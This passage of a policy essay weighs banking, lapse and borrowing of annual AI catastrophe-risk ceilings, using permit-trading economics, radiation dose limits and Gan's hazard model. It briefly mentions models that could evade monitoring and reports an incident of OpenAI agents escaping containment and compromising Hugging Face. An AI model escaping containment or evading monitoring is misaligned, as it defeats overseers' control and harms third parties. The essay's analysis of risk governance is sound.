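Even if developers believe the promise that they can use their savings later, it reduces risk only to the extent that it makes them more cautious. Suppose a developer's ceilings add up to 2% over a lifetime. Under lapse, it would use a share f of every ceiling, for a total of 2f percent. Under banking, it would use half of every ceiling and later a share g of its savings, for a total of 1 + g percent. Banking is safer only if 1 + g is less than 2f. If the developer would use 90% of its allowance under lapse and 60% of its savings under banking, the totals are 1.8% and 1.6%, so banking is safer. If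 it would use only 75% of its allowance under lapse, the total under lapse is 1.5%, so lapse is safer.

### When firms put off their cuts

In *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, Kling and Rubin (1997) compare the emissions firms would choose under free banking and borrowing with the emissions that would be best for society. They find that in many cases firms emit too much in early periods and too little in later ones, even though the total is the same.

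In Kling and Rubin's model, as Hasegawa and Salant explain it, pollution does harm only in the period when firms emit it. If costs and harms stay the same over time, the best plan is to cut emissions by the same amount in every period, up to the point where one more cut would cost as much as the harm it prevents. But firms would rather pay later. Suppose a firm must cut a total of one unit over two years that are ten years apart, with the same cost curve in both and interest at 5%. It will cut about 0.38 in the early year and 0.62 in the late one, while the best plan for society is 0.5 in each. Kling and Rubin suggest that a scheme that lets firms delay cuts in this way could even do more harm than no regulation.

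Their remedy is to pay interest on banked permits and charge it on borrowed ones, not to ban banking. At 5% interest, a firm that banks one permit gets 1.05 permits back a year later, and a firm that borrows one owes 1.05. In the simplest case, the price of a permit then stays constant, and firms lose their reason to put off cuts. The remedy works only if the harm from each extra unit of pollution rises at a steady rate as pollution increases, and if the same amount of pollution does the same harm every year.

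Fixed yearly limits would also produce the best outcome in this model, but only if the regulator set every limit correctly. Leiby and Rubin, who extended the remedy in 2001 to pollution that accumulates, concede that it requires a great deal of information about costs and harms. They add that the regulator might prefer simply to issue the right number of permits each year and forbid banking and borrowing. If the regulator doesn't know the right number, a complete ban also stops firms from making cuts in the years when they are cheapest.

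For AI, this result counts mainly against borrowing, because banking can't bring hazard forward from later years. It also depends on discounting future harm in the same way as future costs. If a regulator discounts money but thinks a catastrophe in year 10 would be just as bad as one in year 1, the cheapest way to reach a given lifetime probability is to cut less now and more later.

### Fixed limits against banking when costs are uncertain

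*Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman 2018) makes a broader case by comparing three policies over two periods: a fixed limit for each period, a fixed price on each unit of pollution, and a total that firms can divide between the periods as they like. The regulator has to choose before it knows what cuts will cost. The paper assumes that firms that can bank and borrow know their costs in both periods from the start, which should make that policy look as good as possible. Yet one of the two fixed policies always does better. Weitzman softened "Dominate" to "Can Dominate" in the title of the 2020 journal version.

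The result depends on two slopes. Let c be the rate at which the cost of one more cut rises as a firm cuts more in a given period. Let b be the rate at which the benefit of one more cut falls. If cuts turn out to be more expensive in one period than in the other by an amount d, firms that can bank and borrow will move

x = d/(2c)

units of cuts out of the expensive period and into the cheap one. This saves them cx². But the public now gets uneven protection, and the harm from having less in one period outweighs the gain from having more in the other by bx². The net gain is (c − b)x², which is negative whenever b is larger than c.

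Suppose that c is $400 million, meaning that the cost of cutting hazard by another percentage point rises by $400 million with each point cut, and that cuts cost $200 million a point more in year 1 than in year 2. The developer moves 0.25 points of cuts to year 2 and saves $25 million. If b is $100 million, the public loses about $6 million and the move is worthwhile. If b is $1 billion, the public loses about $63 million, which is more than the developer saves.

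Pollution varies even more under a fixed price than under banking, because a fixed price doesn't fix the total. This is why banking always comes second in Weitzman's main model (see the first two rows of the table). In footnotes, Weitzman also considers the case where harm depends only on the total over both periods.

| What the harm depends on | Slopes | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
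| Each period's pollution | b less than c | Fixed price | Banking and borrowing | Fixed limits |
| Each period's pollution | b greater than c | Fixed limits | Banking and borrowing | Fixed price |
| Only the total | b less than c | Fixed price | Banking and borrowing | Fixed limits |
| Only the total | b greater than c | Banking and borrowing | Fixed limits | Fixed price |

Fixed limits are better only in the second row. Yates and Cronshaw found a similar rule in 2001, according to Hasegawa and Salant. Feng and Zhao found in 2006 that the slopes still determine whether fixed limits are better when firms know only their first-period costs.

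This makes it hard to use Weitzman's result to argue for lapse. If the regulator cares only about the lifetime probability of catastrophe, the harm depends on the total across years, and banking does better than fixed limits whatever the slopes. Counting each year separately doesn't help the case for lapse either, because the expected harm in a year is almost exactly proportional to that year's hazard. One more unit does about as much harm in a risky year as in a safe one, so b is close to zero and fixed limits rank last.

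Fixed limits are the better policy only if harm grows faster than the year's hazard. That could happen if a single large jump in capability is more dangerous than its measured hazard implies. It would also happen if people have a right not to bear more than the ceiling in any one year, because exceeding the ceiling would then be a serious wrong in itself. In that second case, the argument for fixed limits rests on the moral claim, and the economics only follows from it.

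Weitzman lists many restrictive assumptions, and several of them fit AI badly:

- The two periods have the same cost and benefit curves, apart from random shifts in cost. AI models will probably change a great deal between year 1 and year 4.
- Cuts in one period don't affect costs in the next. In Gan's model, safety research done now reduces the hazard of every later model.
- Shocks to costs are unrelated to shocks to benefits. If a developer found that its models could evade monitoring, cuts would become more expensive, and the assessor might also have underestimated the danger. Banking would let the developer postpone cuts at the worst time.
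- Firms can borrow as freely as they can bank.
- The regulator can't revise its policy between the two periods.

*Bankable Prices* (Heutel, 2018) drops the last of these assumptions. If the regulator can observe the first period's shocks and adjust its policy for the second, banking has an extra advantage whatever the slopes, because firms know more than the regulator and can spread the shocks over both periods. Banking may then beat fixed limits even when b is greater than c. This requires firms and the regulator to predict each other's choices correctly, which Heutel admits may be unrealistic. AI developers would have to predict how a regulator would respond to discoveries about models that don't exist yet.

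Heutel also shows that a price can be bankable, meaning a firm can choose which period's price to pay on its emissions. In a rough calculation for climate policy, making the price bankable added about a tenth as much benefit as switching from fixed limits to a price.

A regulator could also let unused allowance lapse and charge developers for the hazard they create. Weitzman points out that a price together with limits on quantity can do better than either alone. Suppose the charge is $100 million for each percentage point of hazard. A developer that could add 0.4 percentage points by releasing a model in November, before its safety team has finished testing, would then pay $40 million for that hazard, even if its remaining allowance was about to expire. This would give it a reason to stay below the ceiling without the regulator having to promise it a larger allowance later. But the charge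 would have to outweigh the profit from releasing early, and that profit could change every time a competitor released a stronger model.

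## The case for limited banking and little or no borrowing

In year 4 of the halving example, a careful developer may incur eight times the ceiling under free banking, but only the ceiling itself if unused allowances lapse. Supporters of limited banking want a rule between these two that still rewards developers for staying under their ceilings. They think the regulator should limit how much saved allowance a developer can use in any one year, and should forbid borrowing or permit very little.

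### Why saving and borrowing get different treatment

Banking and borrowing both leave the lifetime probability of catastrophe unchanged. But a developer that banks takes less risk than the law allows before it exceeds an annual ceiling, while one that borrows takes the extra risk first and promises to take less later. If it breaks that promise, the public has borne the extra risk and got nothing in return.

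Borrowed allowance is hard to repay when the annual ceilings keep falling. In the halving example, the ceilings for year 5 and all later years add up to 0.125%. A developer that borrows 0.1% in year 4 has only 0.025% left for all later years, and a single model with a state hazard of 0.01% a year would use that up in two and a half years. The regulator would then have to shut the developer down or forgive the debt. A developer that instead used 0.1% saved from earlier years would incur the same hazard in year 4 and still have every later ceiling in full.

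Borrowing also commits the regulator to ceilings it may want to change. Suppose AI models turn out in year 5 to be more dangerous than expected, and the regulator halves the remaining ceilings, to a total of 0.0625%. The developer that borrowed 0.1% has already used more than its entire remaining allowance.

A small overdraft could still be justified. An assessor might raise its risk estimate for an existing model in November and put a developer over its ceiling, although the developer has done nothing new. The regulator could let developers borrow up to a tenth of the next year's ceiling, with interest if it wanted to discourage borrowing. In year 4, a developer could then borrow at most 0.00625%, which would cover a revised estimate up to 5% above that year's ceiling but not a dangerous new model.

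### What each limit would permit

The table compares lapse with five ways of treating savings. In the year 4 and year 10 columns, the developer has used half its allowance in every earlier year. In the last column, it uses half for three years and then as much as the rule permits.

| Rule | Most hazard in year 4 | Most hazard in year 10 | Most hazard over its lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free banking | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
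| 2-for-1 discount | 0.5625% | 0.501% | 1.5625% |
| Expiry after two years | 0.5% | 0.0078% | 1.5% |
| Half the balance cancelled every year | 0.3125% | 0.0107% | 1.3125% |
| Single-year maximum of twice the ceiling | 0.25% | 0.0039% | 1.375% |
| Lapse | 0.125% | 0.002% | 1.125% |

Under a 2-for-1 discount, the developer gives up two units of saved allowance for each unit of hazard above the year's ceiling. Its balance of 0.875% therefore covers 0.4375%, and with the 0.125% issued for year 4 it may incur 0.5625% that year. This is well below what free banking would allow, but the balance keeps growing relative to the ceiling. By year 10 the developer may incur about 256 times the ceiling, and even a 10-for-1 discount would let it incur 52 times the ceiling.

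The discount also makes banking less attractive. In the earlier two-year cost example, free banking cut the developer's costs from $225 million to $150 million. With a 2-for-1 discount, the developer would bank a third of a percentage point instead of half, and its costs would fall only to about $208 million. In return, its total hazard would fall from 1.5% to about 1.33%.

**Expiry after two years.** Each year's unused allowance remains valid for two more years, as American fuel-economy credits expire after a set time. In year 4 the developer still has 0.25% from year 2 and 0.125% from year 3, but the 0.5% it saved in year 1 has expired. Together with year 4's new allowance, that lets it incur 0.5%. The most a developer may incur is always four times the year's ceiling, so that maximum falls as the ceiling does.

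That result assumes that developers must use each year's new allowance before their savings. If the developer could use its oldest allowance first, it would cover its hazard in years 2 and 3 with savings from year 1 and keep the newer allowance. Only 0.125% would expire before year 4, and the developer could then incur 0.875%, or seven times the ceiling.

**Cancelling part of the balance.** If the regulator cancels half of every balance at the end of each year, the developer has a balance of 0.1875% after three years, so it may incur 0.3125% in year 4, which is 2.5 times the ceiling. The multiple still rises, but slowly, reaching 5.5 in year 10. A regulator could instead cancel only the part of a balance above some threshold, as the European Union does with allowances in its carbon market's reserve.

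**A single-year maximum.** If a developer may never incur more than twice the year's ceiling, it may incur at most 0.25% in year 4, whatever its balance. This is the tightest limit in the table apart from lapse, but it doesn't always cost the developer money. In the two-year cost example, the developer wants to incur 1% in year 2, exactly twice that year's ceiling, so it keeps the full $75 million saving.

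With a larger balance, though, a developer can never use much of what it saved. The ceilings from year 4 onwards add up to 0.25%, so a developer that incurs twice the ceiling in risk every year from then on uses only 0.25 percentage points of its 0.875% balance and can never use the other 0.625. To let it use the whole balance eventually, the regulator would have to set the maximum at 4.5 times the ceiling, which would permit 0.5625% in year 4. The maximum must also be a multiple of the current ceiling, because a fixed maximum of 0.25% a year would be 128 times the ceiling by year 10.

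**Release after a fresh safety case.** A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under this rule, a developer's savings stay frozen until it makes a new one for something specific, such as running a named model for six months. It may then incur between 0.125% and 1.0% risk in year 4, depending on how much the regulator releases.

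This would stop a developer from relying on evidence about the much weaker models it had in year 1. But a developer with strong evidence that its new model is safe will usually have a low hazard estimate, so it will need little of its savings. Most requests to use savings would come from developers whose models look dangerous. The regulator would therefore have to ask what else the developer could do, such as wait three months or restrict the model, and sometimes refuse. If it refused often, developers would save little of their unused allowance.

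A regulator can combine these limits. Relying on a discount without a single-year maximum would be odd, for example, because the discount alone permits such large multiples of the annual allowance in later years.

### Choosing a trading ratio

The 2-for-1 discount is a trading ratio of the kind Leiby and Rubin (2001) study in *Intertemporal permit trading for the control of greenhouse gas emissions*. They show that a regulator can bring about the best path of emissions and output for society by correctly setting both the total amount of emissions and the ratio at which firms exchange permits between years. If the total is wrong, firms emit too much or too little overall, and if the ratio is wrong, they emit at the wrong times even if the total is right.

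For greenhouse gases, their formula for the best trading rate can be written as

q = D/V − δ.

Here D is the harm that one more ton in the air does this year, V is the present value of all the harm it will do from now on, and δ is the share of the gas that leaves the air each year. If q is positive, firms should earn interest on saved permits.

The formula combines two effects of emitting a ton next year instead of this year. The public avoids this year's harm, which is a reason to reward the delay. But part of a ton emitted today would have left the air by next year, while the delayed ton would still be whole, so the reward should be smaller. Suppose that a ton does $2 of harm this year and $50 in total, and that 1% of the gas decays each year. Then q is 4% ($2 divided by $50) minus 1%, or 3%, and a firm that saves one permit should get 1.03 permits next year.

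For AI hazard, D would become the value of one more year without a catastrophe, because moving hazard to next year also delays any catastrophe it causes by a year. V would become the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy from then on. The decay rate would be zero if the regulator cares about the lifetime probability of catastrophe, since accumulated hazard never decays.

How fast saved allowance should grow then depends on whose future counts. For someone with 50 years to live who values every year equally, D/V is 1/50, so saved allowance should grow by 2% a year. For someone who gives equal weight to each of the next 10,000 years, it should grow by 0.01% a year, which is almost the same as one-for-one banking. Saved allowance should not lose value in either case.

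Supporters of a discount therefore need a reason that the greenhouse formula leaves out. The most promising one is that measured hazard may become less reliable as models become more capable. If the true hazard behind each measured unit grew by 10% a year, a saved unit should shrink by about 7% a year even after earning the 2% interest, leaving about 0.8 units after three years. To justify a 2-for-1 discount after three years, the true hazard per measured unit would have to grow by nearly 30% a year.

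Leiby and Rubin also cover pollutants that cause immediate harm as well as harm that accumulates. The equivalent for AI would be harm that grows faster than the year's hazard. In Weitzman's model, fixed limits outperform banking only if harm grows this way. A constant ratio handles such harm poorly, because the right ratio would depend on how much hazard the developer incurred that year. A single-year maximum is a crude way to require a very large number of allowances per unit of hazard above a certain level.

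A ratio could reduce the net cost to society even when governments have negotiated a path of emissions that isn't the best one. Leiby and Rubin derive such a ratio and illustrate the possible gains with a simple simulation. Any schedule for AI hazard would probably be negotiated too.

### A discount that grew with the bank

The closest precedent for a discount is a market in nitrogen oxide allowances that a group of north-eastern US states ran from 1999 to 2002. Nitrogen oxides help form smog in hot weather, so the programme capped emissions from May to September each year. Power plants and other large sources could bank unused allowances for later summers.

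EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004) explains why the states limited banking. They feared that firms would use many saved allowances in a single summer and push emissions far above the cap. Firms would also be most likely to need their savings in hot summers, when demand for electricity was high and smog was often at its worst. The same problem may arise with AI if developers most want to use saved allowances when their models are most dangerous.

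The states' answer, called *progressive flow control*, took effect when the total bank exceeded 10% of the cap. They chose 10% by estimating how much extra fossil-fuel power the region might need if nuclear plants went out of service. The regulator divided 10% of the cap by the size of the bank to find the share of each firm's banked allowances that could cover one ton of emissions each. Firms needed two of the remaining banked allowances to cover each ton.

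In EPA's example, the cap is 300,000 tons and firms have banked 35,000 allowances. The one-for-one share is 30,000/35,000, or about 86%. A firm with 1,000 banked allowances can use 860 of them at full value. The other 140 cover 70 tons, for a total of 930 tons.

| End of season | Allowances in the bank | Share usable one-for-one next season |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 43,585 | 50% |
| 2000 | 60,589 | 36% |
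| 2001 | 78,746 | 27% |

The bank reached 94,163 allowances by the end of 2002, more than 40% of a year's cap. If firms had used a bank of 40% in one summer, they would have exceeded the cap by 40% without the discount and by 25% with it.

No such summer came, and emissions stayed below the cap every year, as the states wanted, but EPA says too many other things were changing to credit the discount for this. It concludes that flow control had little effect on emissions and did little harm to firms or the market. The programme therefore shows that a regulator can run such a rule, but not that the rule would restrain firms that badly wanted to use their saved allowances.

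Firms did surrender about 26,500 allowances at the two-for-one rate, even though allowances were plentiful. About 90% of these would have become worthless when a new federal programme replaced the states' market, so firms chose to use them at half value rather than lose them. The other 2,600 or so made up less than 0.5% of all allowances surrendered in those three years. Many of these transactions were tiny, and EPA suspects that some firms didn't think it worth the trouble to find a better deal.

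The design also had faults that would matter for AI. A firm couldn't know what its saved allowances would be worth, because the discount depended on how many everyone else had saved. And the rule limited emissions over a summer, while smog depends on emissions over a few hours. Some critics opposed flow control for that reason.

The same formula would do little under a steep schedule. In year 4 of the halving example, it would let a developer use 0.0125% of its savings at full value and the other 0.8625% at half value. The developer could then incur about 0.569% risk that year, slightly more than under a flat 2-for-1 discount. The formula worked on a bank that was less than half the annual cap, whereas this developer's balance is seven times its annual ceiling.

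### Averaging radiation doses

Rules on radiation at work have dealt with a similar problem for decades. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (ICRP, 2007) assumes that the risk of cancer and inherited disease rises in proportion to dose, even at low doses, by about 5% per sievert, so doses can be added up, much as hazards can. The ICRP is an independent body, and most national rules are based on its advice.

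The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) limits workers' radiation doses to an average of 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year over defined five-year periods, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year, according to ICRPaedia's *Dose limits*. The Health Physics Society explains that the ICRP first judged a total of about 1 sievert over a working life to be tolerable, which comes to 20 mSv a year, and then allowed up to 50 mSv in one year for flexibility. A regulator would follow the same steps if it fixed a cumulative budget for AI hazard and then added a single-year maximum. If that maximum were also 2.5 times the annual ceiling, it would be 0.3125% in year 4, when the ceiling is 0.125%.

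However, averaging permits borrowing as well as saving. A worker can receive 50 mSv in each of the first two years of a period and nothing in the other three. A worker could also receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two years of the next, for a total of 200 mSv in four years. A regulator could prevent this by applying the limit to every run of five consecutive years.

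The ICRP is less flexible about the public, whose basic limit is 1 mSv a year. It allows a higher dose in a single year only in special circumstances, and only if the five-year average stays within 1 mSv a year. People exposed to AI risk are more like the public than like radiation workers, because most have no part in the activity that creates the risk.

An older American rule let unused dose build up over a career. It limited a worker's total dose to 5(N − 18) rem, where N was the worker's age and one rem is 10 mSv. OSHA's *Maximum Permissible Dose Equivalent for Occupational Exposure* reproduces a 1975 table that combined this formula with an annual limit of 5 rem for planning and an annual limit of 10 to 15 rem applied afterwards. Someone who first worked with radiation at 40 would start with an unused total of 110 rem, without having done anything to reduce their exposure.

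By 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted to remove the formula. In a letter that year, it described the removal as part of a wider effort to strengthen its standards and keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. That principle fits poorly with a formula that lets workers receive every unused rem later.

The formula was gone by the NRC's 1991 revision. Some commenters on the draft pointed out that the ICRP's system controlled annual doses, and the NRC (1991) agreed that its rules no longer contained a cumulative limit. According to the Federal Register (1991), about 97% of workers in four of the most exposed industries had received less than 2 rem in 1987, which the NRC attributed to ALARA. Few of them would have needed to use unused allowance from earlier years.

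Dropping the formula lowered the maximum dose a worker could receive in one year, but not the maximum over a career. A worker who received 5 rem every year from 18 to 65 would reach 235 rem under either rule. The American counterpart of the ICRP had suggested limiting the total to 1 rem per year of age, or 65 rem at 65. The NRC didn't adopt this, saying that scientists first needed to reach more agreement. Letting unused AI allowance lapse would similarly lower the maximum risk allowed in one year, but not the maximum total over many years.

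The 1991 rules still let workers exceed the annual limit through *planned special exposures*. The NRC sets separate yearly and lifetime limits for these and counts any dose above the ordinary limit against them, including doses from accidents. This resembles releasing a banked balance for a specific purpose, except that workers don't earn the extra dose by staying under the limit.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to let workers use unused dose from earlier years again. Under the proposal, called a planned occupational dose limit extension, a worker could exceed the annual limit if the employer took certain steps and the total dose stayed within a multiyear limit. The law firm Pillsbury says the worker could receive at most twice the annual limit in a year and would need enough past unused dose to cover the excess. ASNT, a professional society for industrial testing, citing NPR, gives the limits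 as 10 rem in one year and 25 rem over five years.

| Rule for workers | Most in one year | Limit over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| ICRP | 50 mSv | 100 mSv in five years |
| Older American formula, with the 1975 limits | 100–150 mSv | 50 mSv for each year since age 18 |
| NRC since 1991, apart from special exposures | 50 mSv | None |
| NRC proposal of 2026 | 100 mSv | 250 mSv in five years |

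The proposal is very close to limited banking for AI. It caps any single year at twice the ceiling, counts only recent savings, and doesn't permit borrowing.

But the NRC would also abolish ALARA, which has required employers to reduce doses below the limits where they reasonably can. It would replace ALARA with set precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, reported in July that the NRC expected to finalise its new rules in the coming months.

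The NRC therefore removed accumulation while it was strengthening ALARA, and its current proposal to remove ALARA would allow a limited form of accumulation. But an AI regulator could combine the two by letting developers bank unused allowance while still requiring them, whatever their balance, to make any further cut in hazard that was cheap enough.

### Limiting risk from moment to moment

Every rule so far applies to risk over a year or a season. Nuclear plants also have rules for much shorter periods, because operators sometimes take safety equipment out of service for repair while the reactor is running. This raises the expected rate of damage to the reactor core.

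Older rules set a fixed repair time for each piece of equipment. Under *risk-managed technical specifications*, which the NRC has allowed American nuclear plants to adopt, the operator calculates the time from a model of the plant's current risk. The industry's guidance for these rules, NEI 06-09, contains three limits. The extra probability of core damage that builds up during the repair may not exceed 1 in 100,000. The operator may not choose to put the plant in a condition where the rate of core damage is above 1 in 1,000 a year, however briefly. And the repair may not take more than 30 days, even if the extra risk is very small.

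The first limit is on hazard multiplied by time. If a repair adds 1 in 2,000 a year to the rate of core damage, the operator reaches the limit of 1 in 100,000 after about 7 days. If it adds 1 in 10,000 a year, the operator would take about 36 days to reach it, so the 30-day limit applies instead.

An annual ceiling on AI hazard has no equivalent of the second limit. Even under lapse, a developer could incur its whole 0.125% for year 4 in a single week, at 52 times the average rate. A regulator could add a maximum rate, for example ten times the year's average, which would spread the same hazard over at least five weeks. This would work for state hazard, because a developer can run a dangerous model for fewer hours or with fewer copies. It would work less well for step hazard, which a developer may incur all at once when it first runs a more capable model.

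## Is one large capability jump more dangerous than the same risk spread over years?

If an assessor correctly estimates that a new model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, the model adds 1% to the developer's lifetime total whether it arrives in year 1 or year 4. Both sides can accept this. Anyone who objects to a developer saving up its allowance for one large capability jump has to show that the jump is riskier than estimated, or that it makes something else more dangerous.

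In Weitzman's comparison, fixed yearly limits do better than banking only if harm grows faster than the year's hazard, which could happen for four reasons. Assessors may find a large jump harder to judge than several small ones. The jump leaves a more dangerous model in service while the yearly limits keep shrinking. Several developers may use their saved allowances in the same year. And a developer that jumps misses whatever it would have learned from the models in between.

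### Large jumps are harder to assess

Assessors judge a new model partly from evidence about older ones, and that evidence is weaker the more the new model differs from them. But a less certain estimate doesn't by itself mean more danger. If the estimate is 1% and the true hazard is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the chance of catastrophe is still about 1%. A large jump is more dangerous than estimated only if assessors tend to underestimate risk, and by more when the jump is large.

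Assessors who extrapolate from earlier steps might underestimate the risk of one large jump by more than that of several small ones if the danger is accelerating. In Gan's scenario, which runs from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top human experts, the hazard of each further bit of capability triples by the halfway point and triples again by the end. If that range is divided into four equal steps, a lab at full speed incurs hazards of about 0.13, 0.22, 0.38 and 0.66. An assessor who expects each step to be as dangerous as the last will underestimate each later step by 42% if the lab goes one step at a time. If the lab takes the last three steps at once, the assessor will predict a total hazard of 0.38 when the true figure is 1.26, an underestimate of 70%.

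An assessor who knew the shape of the capability curve wouldn't make this mistake, but recent trends have been easy to misjudge. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four capability measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models. A straight line through the earlier data would have given forecasts that were too low.

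The size of a jump is also hard to define. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. A ten-point gain on a benchmark may be a small improvement at one end of the scale and a huge one at the other. If Lewis is right, the four steps above are equal only in Gan's model, and a regulator that wanted to limit the size of jumps would have to choose a scale more or less arbitrarily.

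### A more dangerous model stays in service

In the halving example, a careful developer can incur 1% risk in year 4. Suppose it uses 0.8% on the step to a much stronger model, which then has a state hazard of 0.2% a year. By the end of year 4, it has used up its banked allowance. The ceiling for year 5 is 0.0625%, enough to run the model for about 114 days, and the ceiling for year 6 is enough for about 57 days.

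If the regulator enforces the ceilings, this causes no extra risk, because the developer has to make the model safer or switch it off. But the regulator may not enforce them. By year 5 the model may have millions of customers, and the developer will ask for an exception. If the regulator let the model run unchanged for ten years, the model would add 2% of hazard, as much as the developer's entire lifetime budget.

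A regulator could prevent this by requiring the developer, before it takes the step, to set aside enough allowance to operate the new model. If the developer had to cover three years of operation, it would have to set aside 0.6%. Its savings and the ceilings for years 4 to 6 come to about 1.09%, which would leave 0.49% for the step instead of 0.8%.

The problem, though, comes from how capable the model is much more than from how suddenly the developer built it. A developer that reached the same capability through four small steps would have the same model in year 5, with the same state hazard, and would have run the intermediate models for longer. Banking matters here mainly because, without savings, the ceilings would have stopped the developer before it reached that capability.

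### Several developers at once

If three careful developers each used 1% in year 4, their combined hazard would be 3%, compared with combined ceilings of 0.375%. The chance of a catastrophe that year would be just under 3%. If they took turns over three years instead, the total chance over those years would also be just under 3%, as long as one developer's jump didn't affect the danger from another's.

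Concentrating the risk in one year would probably have some effect. The same people would have to assess three unfamiliar models that year, and the same responders would have to act if something went wrong. The developers might also rely on the same safety method, with a flaw that nobody has found. If each developer's 1% estimate were correct, a shared flaw wouldn't make a catastrophe more likely. If all three models would fail together or not at all, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1%, not 3%. But a shared flaw would probably mean that all three estimates were too low.

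Spreading one country's risk over more months can make the world less safe when other developers are outside the regime. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind and keeps racing. In this model, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance. The ceiling slows the leader late, when AI systems are most capable, which gives the follower time to catch up. Two countries then have dangerous frontier systems instead of one.

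### How Gan's model works

Whether a developer loses anything by skipping intermediate models depends on how safety research works. Gan describes this with a three-part model of ceilings and deadlines.

- **Computing power.** A lab divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed these get 45%, 50% and 5%. The total doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the speed of progress, and the best model at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as the one at the start.
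- **Safety knowledge.** Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later model as well as the current one. A month of research at the usual 5% removes 8.3% of all later hazard. More computing power helps, but with diminishing returns. A lab that puts everything into safety learns only 2.7 times as fast.
- **Hazard.** If F is capability and v is the speed at which it rises, the hazard per month is

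λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard and k the step hazard per unit of capability, both before any protection from safety research.

In this model, a lab at full speed takes about 15 months to get halfway through the range of capability and only 3 more to cover the other half. Its hazard rises from about 0.5% a month to 120% a month. A hazard rate can exceed 100%, and a full month at 120% would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last 3 months.

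That last figure comes from Gan's inputs rather than evidence. Gan assumes that three quarters of the hazard lies in the second half of the capability range and that state and step hazard contribute equally. The 18 months, the year of permissible delay and the fall in risk from 75% to 40% under regulation are the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan gets the 8.3% by treating regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and calculating how productive safety research must be for the pause to reduce risk that much.

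Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave a 25% chance of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Using lower figures in the scenario scales down the hazards and the matching ceiling together, so the feasibility results don't change. The model is therefore useful for comparing rules, but it can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is.

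### A safer path that breaks the ceiling

The table compares five paths through Gan's scenario, which has a monthly ceiling of 4.92%. The total and peak hazards follow from Gan's formulas and probabilities.

| Path | Chance of catastrophe | Total hazard | Highest hazard per month | Meets the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 1.39 | 120% | No |
| Slow down only when the ceiling requires it | 64.5% | 1.04 | 4.9% | Yes |
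| 12-month safety pause, then the original pace | 15% | 0.16 | 12.9% | No |
| Cheapest schedule that meets the ceiling | 8% | 0.08 | 4.9% | Yes |
| A year with everything on safety, then all spare computing power | 2% | 0.02 | 0.6% | Yes |

The second path complies with a monthly ceiling and the third does not, although the third is more than four times safer. The lab on the second path reaches the ceiling after about 13 months, then slows down just enough to stay there for the next 17. The lab on the third path does no capability research for a year and uses the freed computing power for safety. It then repeats its old schedule, and its hazard stays far below the ceiling until the final month, when it reaches about 7.1% and exceeds the ceiling by 2.2 percentage points. The lab would have had to pause for 17.2 months to stay below the ceiling throughout, but the deadline allows only 12.

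With banking, the lab could cover that excess, because by the start of the last month it would have saved about 134 percentage points of unused hazard and would need only 2.2 of them. A single-month maximum of twice the ceiling would still allow that excess. A cumulative budget of 0.16 would also sort these paths correctly, permitting the pause and ruling out the second path.

But the monthly ceilings alone guarantee only that the chance of catastrophe stays below 77.2%. Letting the lab bank all its unused allowance under those ceilings would give no better guarantee, and it would permit far worse paths than the third, including the unregulated path after a short wait. The example therefore supports a tight cumulative budget more than it supports adding banking to a loose ceiling.

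Gan's results also suggest that spreading risk out is not safe in itself. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power stretches the 18 months to 30 and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab operates each model for longer and gets no protection in return. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is still 75%, a lab that slows down to stay under the monthly ceiling can end up with a 95% chance even when safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan's central estimate, because it is exposed to the risk for many more months.

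### What the models in between would have taught

Developers learn about danger partly from failures they can recover from. In the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. A developer that had skipped that generation of models might have first met the same failure in a system able to do much more damage.

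A developer saves allowance mostly by not building more capable models, so one with a large balance may have gone years without a new model to learn from. It can study its old model instead. Whether that is enough depends on how much more it would learn from a stronger model, and on whether lessons from earlier models still apply to later ones.

Gan tests this by moving the 12-month safety pause to different dates. If research is equally productive at every level of capability and its results keep their value, the best time to pause is at the start. The table shows what changes if the strongest model makes research three times as productive, or if half of what the lab knows becomes useless over the period.

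| Research on the strongest model | Knowledge kept to the end | Best month to start the pause | Chance of catastrophe if the lab starts at once | Chance if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As productive as at the start | All | 0 | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| As productive as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 30.2% | 27.1% |

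Building stronger models first lowers the risk noticeably only in the last row, by about 3 percentage points. The idea that a later pause is more valuable comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). As Gan describes it, the paper divides development into phases and finds that stronger models can make later safety research more productive. The AI Futures Project similarly wants most of any slowdown to come late, when the risk of going too fast is highest and AI models are capable enough to help with alignment and governance.

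Waiting too long to pause is also dangerous. In the version of the model where a paused lab keeps its safety share at 5%, a short pause that begins after month 15.9 adds more hazard than it removes, because the lab's current AI system is already very dangerous by then and there is little later hazard left to reduce.

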